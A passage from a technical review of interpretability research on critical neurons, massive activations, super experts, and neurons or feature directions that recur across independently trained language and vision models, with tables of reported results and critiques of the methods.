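They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set neurons to zero cumulatively, one at a time from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on a 30-token text had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. The table gives the effect on a larger sample of Wikipedia text.

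| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 13.36 | 379,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract links that figure to a model with 72 billion weights. In that larger model, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,000, but the model's score still fell to zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and code.

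The collapse is sudden in several models, though not in all. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing any one of the four neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 13.7. Removing any three raised it to between 15 and 30, and removing all four raised it to 387,000. Rescaling could explain this, because one remaining extreme value may still dominate the first token's list of values. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, however, even removing 1,000 neurons did not raise perplexity a hundredfold on the search text.

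Most of the critical neurons are in the first or last few layers, in the matrix that produces the MLP block's output. They therefore seem to be individual numbers in that output rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense. This means they may be linked to super weights. The four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B all belong to the output vector of a single MLP neuron, and each affects a different channel of the residual stream. Qin and colleagues also found four critical neurons in the instruction-following version of this model. Comparing the positions of the critical neurons and super weights would show whether they involve the same four channels. Qin and colleagues suggested a connection between critical neurons and attention sinks but did not test it.

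### A fuse or a shared computation?

A unit whose removal ruins every task might keep the network within its working range without processing anything about the tasks. Similarly, removing the fuse from a circuit stops every appliance on it, although the fuse does none of their work.

One way to test whether a unit performs a computation is to replace its output with a constant. If it does, its output should depend on the input, and the constant should harm the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) ran this test on two Llama 2 models, setting the extreme activations either to zero or to their average over many texts. According to the summary in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), zeroing severely harmed the models, but using the average caused no significant harm. The extreme activations therefore carry almost no information about the particular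 text. A study would include them in a shared core if it ablated by zeroing, but not if it ablated by averaging.

When Qin and colleagues halved the critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 6.1. Cutting them to 30% of their normal size raised it to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their sign raised it to just 26. It seems that these values must be large but need not be exact, which fits the fuse interpretation. A 20% reduction had almost no effect, which shows how gradient-based attribution scores can miss such units.

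If the extreme activations were essential, models trained without them should also perform worse. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a seven-billion-weight model from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
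| Rescaling replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate that can switch off each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. A model can evidently have sinks without extreme activations, and can predict text equally well without either. Models with equal perplexity may still differ on particular tasks, but the standard model's dependence on extreme activations seems to come from its design rather than from anything language modeling requires.

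Sinks seem to let a head switch itself off, since models hardly use them when a gate does this instead. Many tasks may share the computation that determines when a head switches off, but that computation depends on the head's queries, and the extreme activations only provide the fixed target.

The evidence is less clear for the weights that create these activations. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the extreme activation it normally produces, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. Even that figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31%. The super weight also acts on all the other tokens, so it may contribute to ordinary computation there.

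The same could be true of super experts. Su and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by giving the first token the average output of each super expert and skipping these experts on all other tokens. If the model recovered, the fuse interpretation would explain the damage; otherwise, the super experts must also do something for the rest of the text.

### Are super experts members of the committee?

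In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the super experts are expert 54 in layer 3 and expert 38 in layer 4. Of the layers where Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the standing committee, only layer 3 has a super expert that could also belong to the committee. Masking the committee there did the least damage, so super experts cannot explain most of the harm.

Removing both super experts lowered the model's MMLU score from 55.0% to 41.8%, a much smaller loss than masking the committee in a single late layer caused. This comparison is rough because the intact model's score differs between the two studies, which suggests that the questions were asked or graded differently.

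There is little reason to expect the committee and the super experts to be the same experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues chose the committee by its routing weight at the last token of a question, while super experts stand out at the first token. A role that mostly concerns one token would barely affect an average over a whole text, so a ranking by average use could easily miss super experts. Removing widely shared experts from Command A+ had a mild effect, but that does not rule out super experts in that model.

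## Neurons that recur in independently trained models

Separately trained models may also each contain a version of the same neuron, which researchers have to identify by its behaviour. Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried matching one neuron with one, one with several, and groups with groups in *Convergent Learning* (2015). Most of the results below come from matching single neurons. They are easy to interpret, but this method misses anything that two models spread over many neurons.

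### Rosetta neurons in vision models

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) named such neurons after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts. It compared eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, passed them to the other models, and recorded where in each image each unit was active. They counted two units as a match if each was among the five units in its own model that correlated best with the other.

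Typically, about 50 concepts passed this test, including the outline of an object, the colour red and a person's hand. Some of the models had learned from labelled images, some from captioned images and some from images alone, so the concepts probably come from the images rather than from one kind of training.

The researchers also searched for generator inputs that lowered the activation of a matched unit. In one case, the search turned a full glass of beer into an empty one. This suggests that the unit is related to the beer, although the search could have changed the activations of other units too. Correlation can also mislead. For example, in an image of a dog whose tongue was not visible, matched units in two models were active where the tongue would usually be.

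### A few per cent of the neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. This is the most favourable case for finding matches. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activation correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens.

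With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will usually correlate fairly well. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, which carry about the same information, and looked for the best match among these mixtures:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

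A neuron's excess is the average correlation of its best matches minus the correlation of the best mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar measure to five versions of GPT-2 Small late in training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. They found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next.

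Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear role. They identified some of the neurons in the table by what activates them and others by their effects.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do |
|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word; for 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responds mainly to that letter |
| Previous token | Respond to the token before, for example if it contains a comma |
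| Position | Respond to how far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Semantic | Respond to a topic or kind of text, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada |
| Prediction and suppression | Raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years |
| Entropy | Make the model more or less certain about the next token |
| Attention deactivation | Turn an attention head off by directing its attention to the start of the text |

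Some of these neurons, such as those that track position or switch off an attention head, could be useful in almost any task, including arithmetic and translation. A neuron for places in Canada also recurs, though it is useful for far fewer tasks.

The results did not establish whether the share falls as models grow. GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share than GPT-2 Small, but Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 Small and a share close to GPT-2 Medium's. The measure may also depend on model size. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the best correlation with a random mixture might rise faster with model size than the best correlation with a neuron. The excess would then shrink even if the neurons matched just as well.

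### Matching neurons in models with up to 30 billion weights

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied many more sizes and did not subtract a baseline. To compare neuron u in one model with neuron v in another, they ran both models on the same inputs and computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

similarity(u, v) = (1/N) × Σₜ [(uₜ − μᵤ) / σᵤ] × [(vₜ − μᵥ) / σᵥ]

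Here uₜ and vₜ are the activations at position t in the text or image, N is the number of positions, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The similarity is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Neurons u and v count as a match only if v correlates with u better than any other neuron in the second model does, and u correlates with v better than any other neuron in the first. Language models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.

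The language models came from four families: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Meta's OPT. They had about 100 million to 30 billion weights and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families and compared them on about 10 million tokens.

Dravid and colleagues matched diffusion models, which generate images, with models from three families that analyse images (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio). The largest model had about 5 billion weights. The earlier search for Rosetta neurons had failed on diffusion models, possibly because they build up an image over many steps. Dravid and colleagues used versions that need only one step.

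In nearly all these comparisons, the number of recurring neurons followed a power law:

recurring neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. Because it is below 1, larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. The largest language model in the study has roughly fifty times as many neurons as the smallest. With an exponent of 0.6, it would have 50^0.6, or about 10.5, times as many recurring neurons, and their share of all neurons would be 10.5/50, or about a fifth, of the share in the smallest model. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, it would be 14% and 31% of the smallest model's share.

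The power laws fit well, with an R² of around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points. Larger models also tend to be trained differently from smaller ones. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on small Pythia models, comparing two random seeds at each of five sizes, with every model trained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
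|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest and 10 times as many recurring neurons. The fitted exponent is 0.68, within the range for the larger models. The share of neurons that recur in Pythia-160M is about seven times what Gurnee and colleagues reported, because mutual preference between two models is an easier test than a high excess correlation averaged over several. Since the percentages depend on the test used, the trend with size is more meaningful than any single percentage.

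The share of recurring neurons declines with model size only after some training. After 2 billion tokens, the exponent was 1.11, so larger models tended to have a larger share. Pythia-410M had 9,770 recurring neurons at that point, almost twice as many as at the end of training. The exponent settled at about 0.69 after roughly 50 billion tokens.

Predictions may follow a similar pattern. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds quickly come to make similar predictions early in training, then diverge sharply. In larger models, the predictions later become more similar again.

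### How many matches would appear by chance?

The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so even two weakly related neurons can count as a match. If all the similarities were independent random numbers, the rule would still match about half of all neurons. Real neurons are not independent, so the chance level has to be measured experimentally.

Dravid and colleagues ran the procedure on pairs of untrained Pythia models and found between 51 and 143 matches per pair, with no clear relation to model size. They then took pairs of trained models and shuffled the positions for one model in each pair, comparing its activity on one word with the other model's activity on a different word. This left about 20 to 100 matches, again without a steady trend. Most of the thousands of matches in the larger trained models therefore depend on the neurons responding to the same inputs.

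Another possible problem is that many of the universal neurons Gurnee and colleagues found had near duplicates in the same model. If one model has five neurons for a word and the other has one, the mutual rule can count only one pair. The share could therefore fall just because larger models have more duplicates. When Dravid and colleagues relaxed the rule to include neurons that were among each other's few best matches, they found more pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1.

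The power law does not hold for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which shows no steady increase in recurring neurons with model size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps the model's internal activity similar to what it was earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the model arranges features among its neurons, but they did not test this.

### Why important features might get their own neurons

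A feature here is any property of the input that is useful to represent, such as a comma or the fact that the text is JavaScript. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each neuron responds to several features and each feature involves several neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and it would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for neurons of their own. Their mathematical model has six steps:

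1. Rank the features by how much they help the network to make good predictions. The importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.
2. Give each feature an isolation score s. This is the variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. If s is 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variation.
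3. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance × log(1 + s). The logarithm represents diminishing returns: going from a score of 0 to 1 helps as much as going from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7.
4. The scores of all features together cannot exceed a fixed multiple of n, the number of neurons, because each neuron's variation is limited.
5. In the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. Otherwise, the network could gain by taking some from one feature and giving it to another. The extra benefit is importance / (1 + s), so if r₀ is the last rank that gets any isolation, s = (r₀/r)^β − 1. Features beyond r₀ score zero and remain mixed together.
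6. These scores add up to a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. The total is also proportional to n, so r₀ grows as n^(1/β).

Suppose that a feature's neuron recurs in other models if the feature's score is above some threshold. The number of such features is a fixed fraction of r₀, so it also grows as n^(1/β). Since β is greater than 1, it grows more slowly than the number of neurons. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

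For example, suppose β is 2, r₀ is 100 and the threshold is 3. The 50th feature scores (100/50)² − 1 = 3, so the first 50 features have recurring neurons. With about four times as many neurons, r₀ doubles to 200 and the first 100 features meet the threshold. The 50th feature now scores 15, so its neuron responds to little else.

A high score makes a neuron easy to match across models. If a feature scores s in two models, and the rest of the activity in the feature's best neuron in each model is unrelated, the correlation between those two neurons is s / (1 + s). This is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.94 for a score of 15. Networks can mix the less important features in many equally good ways, and each network learns a different mixture, so the neurons that carry these features rarely have a good match.

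This explanation is plausible, but the match with the measured exponents only weakly supports it. Dravid and colleagues did not measure feature importance, so a suitable β can reproduce any exponent between 0 and 1. They also tested the theory in a simulation, which closely recovered the predicted exponents. But they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulation mainly shows that their matching method can detect such a pattern if it exists.

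Fehlauer and colleagues found that, across random seeds, models' predictions become similar faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. This fits the idea that networks represent important features in more similar ways, but models could make the same predictions with quite different neurons.

### The gap in selectivity

The theory also predicts that as models grow, recurring neurons become more selective, as the neuron for the 50th feature did, while the other neurons become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

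A test in language models compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary. If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, its similarities have a high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are. The average kurtosis of recurring neurons rose with model size in the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. For other neurons, it stayed low, and in Pythia it was near zero at every size.

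For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for recurring neurons and fell for the others. GPT-5.4's judgments are not fully reliable. When asked to predict from such examples which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

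Part of the increase in selectivity could come from which neurons count as recurring. Recurring neurons make up a smaller share of larger models. If the most selective neurons are the easiest to match, this smaller share will be more selective on average, even if the neurons themselves are no different. This can't easily explain why the other neurons in vision models become less selective, because that group would then include more of the fairly selective neurons, which should raise its average selectivity.

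Dravid and colleagues used computer code to test how selective a recurring neuron can be. They looked for neurons in Pythia-6.9B that respond to JavaScript in ordinary training text. They chose the recurring neuron with the strongest response and the non-recurring neuron with the strongest response in the same layer. They then used each neuron to search a collection of functions in six programming languages, only about 6% of which was JavaScript. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by its average activation and kept the top 16 million tokens, roughly the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

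Next, they trained GPT-2 XL, which had seen little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. F1 combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected, and a perfect selection scores 1.

| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Other JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
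| Recurring JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Before this training, the perplexity was 6.73. The recurring neuron did almost as well as the true labels. It did as well as prompting Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function, and was twice as fast because it is halfway through the model. The other neuron often responded to PHP, another language for building websites.

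The comparison shows that a neuron found in several models can be extremely specialised. It covers only one neuron of each kind and one programming language, so it does not show how much better recurring neurons are in general.

### Common to models, but not to tasks

The neurons that recur across independently trained models are more specialised by domain in larger models, so recurrence does not imply that a neuron is needed for every task.

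Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each recurring neuron in Pythia models of different sizes and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the text as a whole. A ratio of 1 means that the category is as common in these passages as in the whole text.

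Among recurring neurons in Pythia, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented in larger models, while general prose and conversation declined. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones had not seen a higher proportion of code. Recurring neurons in Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Random samples of other neurons did not, although some favoured particular categories.

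The capacity model could explain this. A small network can isolate only the most important features, many of which are useful in all kinds of text. A larger network can also isolate less important features, including some that matter only in code or mathematics. The general neurons could remain, but they would make up a smaller share of the neurons that recur.

A neuron can recur across models without being useful across tasks. The JavaScript neuron, for example, recurs across models but would probably be of little use for translation or social reasoning. It could belong to a set of neurons for one domain, like those that Han and colleagues found, but not to a core shared by all tasks.

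The evidence so far identifies the text on which neurons are most active, but does not establish which tasks depend on them. A neuron that responds most strongly to code may still contribute to other text at lower activations. A more direct test would be to remove the recurring neurons for one domain and measure the damage to tasks in each of the others.

Two studies removed whole sets of recurring neurons. Dravid and colleagues set 2,672 of them to zero in Pythia-160M, about 7% of all its neurons. Perplexity rose sharply, much more than when they removed the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues also found that removing universal neurons from GPT-2 Small did much more harm than removing others, especially in the first layer. However, they report that removing "all" the other neurons, which make up about 95% of the total, changed little. They may have removed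 only a sample, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

The general damage in Pythia-160M is compatible with the specialisation in larger models, because many of the recurring neurons in such a small model may still be general ones. Some of the damage might also come from zeroing neurons that only keep the network within its working range, as extreme activations do. Attention sinks appear in many models, and Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the token at the start of a text. Setting recurring neurons to their average activation instead of zero would help separate the two effects.

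### Features spread over many neurons

A neuron without a match in another model may still represent something that both models have learned. Suppose one model has a separate neuron for each of 100 unrelated features, while each of another model's 100 neurons combines all the features with equal strength but a different pattern of signs. Both models can contain exactly the same information, yet the correlation between any neuron in the first and any neuron in the second has a magnitude of only 0.1.

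*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this objection in small artificial models. Measured similarity typically rose when sparse autoencoders separated the mixed features before the comparison. The paper found similar increases between real vision networks, using a method that predicts one network's activity from the other's. In a demonstration in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), two networks contained the same features in different mixtures. Their raw activations looked dissimilar, but the recovered features correlated perfectly.

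Dravid and colleagues accept that matching single neurons misses a lot of what models share, because attention heads, circuits and groups of neurons can also carry out shared computations.

Larger models may therefore have as much in common as smaller ones, despite the declining share of recurring neurons. In the capacity model, two networks trained on similar data have the same features in the same order of importance, including those beyond r₀, but mix them differently among their neurons. The exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 describes how fast features get neurons of their own, and the overlap between the features could be complete at every size. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found no reliable relation between model size and universal directions, which need no single-neuron match, across 162 vision models.

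Sparse autoencoders only partly solve the problem. According to the research that Shi and colleagues review, two autoencoders trained with different random seeds find only some of the same features. The features that rarely have a match lie mostly in subspaces that do recur. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) had already proposed comparing the subspaces that groups of neurons span, since two groups can carry the same information even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

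## Directions and features shared across vision networks

To find common features that networks spread over many neurons, researchers can compare directions, or weighted sums of activations, instead of single neurons. But a layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to compare. (Weights have directions too, but the studies below compare activations.)

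Principal component analysis is one such rule. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most from image to image. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, the first component is roughly their sum and the second is the small difference between them. The components are uncorrelated, so near-duplicate neurons don't inflate the count.

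### Predicting one network from another

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored each principal component by how well other networks can predict it:

universality of a component = median(r₁, r₂, …, r_m)

Here r₁ is the accuracy of the prediction from the first of the m other networks, r₂ from the second, and so on. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run 72,128 photographs through the network. For each filter, keep only its strongest response anywhere in the image, then compute the principal components of each layer.
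2. Divide 872 other photographs into five parts. On four of them, fit a linear formula that predicts the component from the activations in another network's layers.
3. Correlate the predicted and actual values on the fifth part. Repeat until each part has served as the test, and average the correlations.
4. Do the same with every other network and take the median.

Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs in a brain scanner, so Chen and Bonner could also measure how well each person's brain activity predicts each component. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores. Chen and Bonner (2025) added this correlation in the published version.

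| Networks | Number | Components | Correlation of universality with brain score | The same, controlling for a component's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design, different random seeds | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures, same task | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One architecture, different tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, different random seeds | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

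In all three trained sets, most components score close to 0 and a small minority close to 1. Chen and Bonner set no threshold for universality, so they give no count of universal components.

The correlation with the brain is highest for the untrained networks, so a high correlation does not show that training makes networks more like the brain. The level of the brain scores is better evidence, because it rises steeply among the most universal components of trained networks but stays fairly low in untrained ones. In the next-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components group photographs of animals, food or sports together, while in untrained networks they mostly reflect gradients of brightness.

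### Are strong directions just easier to predict?

Components with high variance tend to be more universal. Networks may in fact share their strongest directions, but the regression may also miss weaker shared ones. The networks in the first set have about 1,800 components each, while the regression is fitted to only about 700 photographs. Chen and Bonner also used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. A signal that is faint in the predicting network needs large weights, so the regression may miss it even if both networks contain it.

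Several checks partly address this problem. Regression without the penalty gave similar results, as did matching each component with the single activation that correlates best with it, though the scores were lower. Some of the ten strongest components in a layer score as low as components ranked in the hundreds, so high variance alone is not enough for a high score. The link with the brain falls by about half when components of similar rank are compared (last column of the table).

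The rank control addresses the link with the brain, not universality itself. A more direct test would give all directions in the predicting network the same variance and use many more photographs.

Research on people suggests that weak directions can be widely shared. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, aligned different people's brain responses and pooled the weak dimensions into groups to reduce noise. They found that people shared many dimensions, far beyond the few strongest. If the same is true of networks, some components with scores near zero may belong to a shared space that the regression cannot recover one component at a time.

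Gauthaman and colleagues also point out that the usual measures of similarity mostly reflect the strongest dimensions, which weakens another of Chen and Bonner's results. Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components and found little or no drop in its measured similarity to the brain. But universal components tend to be strong, so removing the others would barely change this measure.

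### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* uses no regression for its main score. It covers 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and 51 vision transformers. The researchers ran each model on 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and then:

1. computed the similarity of every pair of photographs from the model's next-to-last layer, on a scale from 0 to 1;
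2. broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a loading of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of two photographs is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on one dimension, for example, contribute 0.4;
3. paired the 50 dimensions of one model with those of another, one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The agreement s is the squared cosine between two lists of loadings;
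4. shuffled the photographs 1,000 times to find the agreement a that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and corrected the score to (s − a) / (1 − a), or zero if this was negative;
5. averaged the corrected scores over the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions score between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of about 0.20. The study sets no cut-off for "universal", and no dimension is universal in a strict sense. Repeating the breakdown on the same model gives a median agreement of 0.84, so the highest-scoring dimension reaches only 64% of this ceiling.

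The study also has better controls for variance. The 50 strongest principal components of the raw pixels, which capture the largest variations in the images, score 0.031 for universality, about the same as random noise (0.030). Within the models, a dimension's universality has almost no relation to how much it contributes to the similarities (median correlation 0.08). Both results are evidence against the idea that strong directions are universal just because they are strong. They apply only to the 50 main dimensions of each model, though, because the study did not compare weaker ones.

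Untrained networks score 0.223 when compared with each other, slightly higher than trained networks compared with each other, but only 0.047 when compared with trained ones. Networks can therefore share dimensions without learning anything, and training replaces these dimensions with a different set.

### What the universal dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions mean, the researchers grouped similar ones and chose 1,059 representatives. They showed 432 people the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on a dimension and asked whether the photographs shared a kind of object or concept, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither.

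Most raters found neither a shared concept nor a shared visual property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared concept, with or without a shared visual property. Individual raters agreed with the majority about 65% of the time, so the labels are noisy, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

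The choice of layer could explain this result, because the next-to-last layer of many models is used to name object categories. The researchers therefore repeated the test at three earlier depths. More universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but universality was much less correlated with concepts in early layers (0.26, compared with 0.61 in the next-to-last layer). A check without human raters supported the main result. Universality correlated at 0.62 with how well the meanings of the objects' names predict a dimension, but did not correlate with how well simple image statistics predict it. All the photographs show everyday objects, so other kinds of image might favour other dimensions.

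Like Chen and Bonner, the researchers found a link with biological vision. Models with higher average scores better predicted activity in the visual cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74). Choices of the odd one out of three objects also matched people's choices 42% of the time when based on the more universal half of a model's dimensions, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

### How strong is the null result?

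Universality varies between models. About a fifth of the models have either no dimensions in the top quarter of all scores or none in the bottom quarter. With 50 dimensions per model, this would almost never happen by chance. The study concludes that no single design choice explains universality, and neither does size or accuracy. The table shows the main comparisons. The p-values for groups of models are corrected for multiple tests.

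| Factor | Models compared | Relation to universality | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 162 | Correlation of 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy at naming objects | 101 | Rank correlation of −0.04 | 0.72 |
| Architecture | 64 | 7% of variance (95% interval −2% to 29%) | 0.33 |
| Task, from removing noise to naming objects | 23 | 60% of variance | < 0.001 |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 | Difference of 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
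| Learning from captions, images or both | 9 | 38% of variance | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger set of training images | 12 | Difference of 0.18 standard deviations | > 0.99 |

The result for size is the most convincing. With 162 models, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value between about −0.07 and 0.23, which rules out a strong linear relation. The interval for architecture does not rule out a moderate effect.

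The training objective has large estimated effects in all three comparisons. Two of these effects are not statistically significant, but with only nine or ten models, an effect would have to be extremely large to be significant. In the third comparison, models trained to recognise objects or scenes had clearly more universal dimensions than models trained on simpler visual tasks.

The evidence on training data is also mixed. Seven models with the same architecture and objective but different web-scale datasets varied less in universality than seven random models would (p = 0.009). This suggests that the choice between such datasets matters little, but the scores must be close because of something the models share, whether the architecture, the objective or the type of data. In another comparison of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and the two trained on varied objects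 scored 0.102 and 0.106.

After further training to match human judgments of similarity, eight of nine models became more universal, and average universality across the nine rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The study therefore supports the claim that no single factor explains universality, but not the claim that training has no effect.

### Training features to be shared

Both of these studies look for matches between directions that they extracted from each model separately. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained a single sparse autoencoder on three models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and a vision transformer that learned to classify images. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations A into a code Z with a few active features from a common list of 6,144. Each also has its own decoder D, which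 turns a code back into activations. Every training step picks one model i at random and uses its code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

A feature that only one model represents can help with only one of the three reconstructions, so the objective favours shared features, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore cannot infer what proportion of a model's own features are shared from the proportion of shared features on the list.

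They measured sharing with the same kind of entropy score that Harrasse and colleagues used for languages. A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models and 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. More than 1,000 features score about 1, and a second group scores around 0.6. The score compares how often the models use a feature, not whether they use it on the same images. On average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's activations in one model coincide with activations in both of the others. For the roughly 100 features that contribute most to the reconstruction, the figure is 50% to 80%.

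Some features are active almost only in DINOv2, including several that respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point.

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each model. Only 23% of the shared features had a reasonably close match in SigLIP's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the vision transformer's. The researchers suggest that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. But two autoencoders trained on the same model also differ, so part of the mismatch may be noise. Comparing two separate autoencoders for each model would show how much of it is.

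The paper reports that the most important features are also the most universal, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's contribution to the reconstruction and the number of times it is active in all three models at once. Part of this correlation arises because features that are active more often tend to contribute more and also have more chances to be active in all three models together. The comparison of 162 models, which does not count activations, found almost no relation between importance and universality.

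Two models can also represent the same feature without using it for the same decision. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained shared features across many layers for pairs of vision models, then traced the circuit each model uses to recognise a class such as "rabbit". The features found in both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, were enough to achieve 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features appeared in only one model's circuit. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model. This transfer is stronger evidence of a common computation than the overlap between circuits, because the training objective encourages overlap.

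## Weight subspaces shared by hundreds of fine-tuned models

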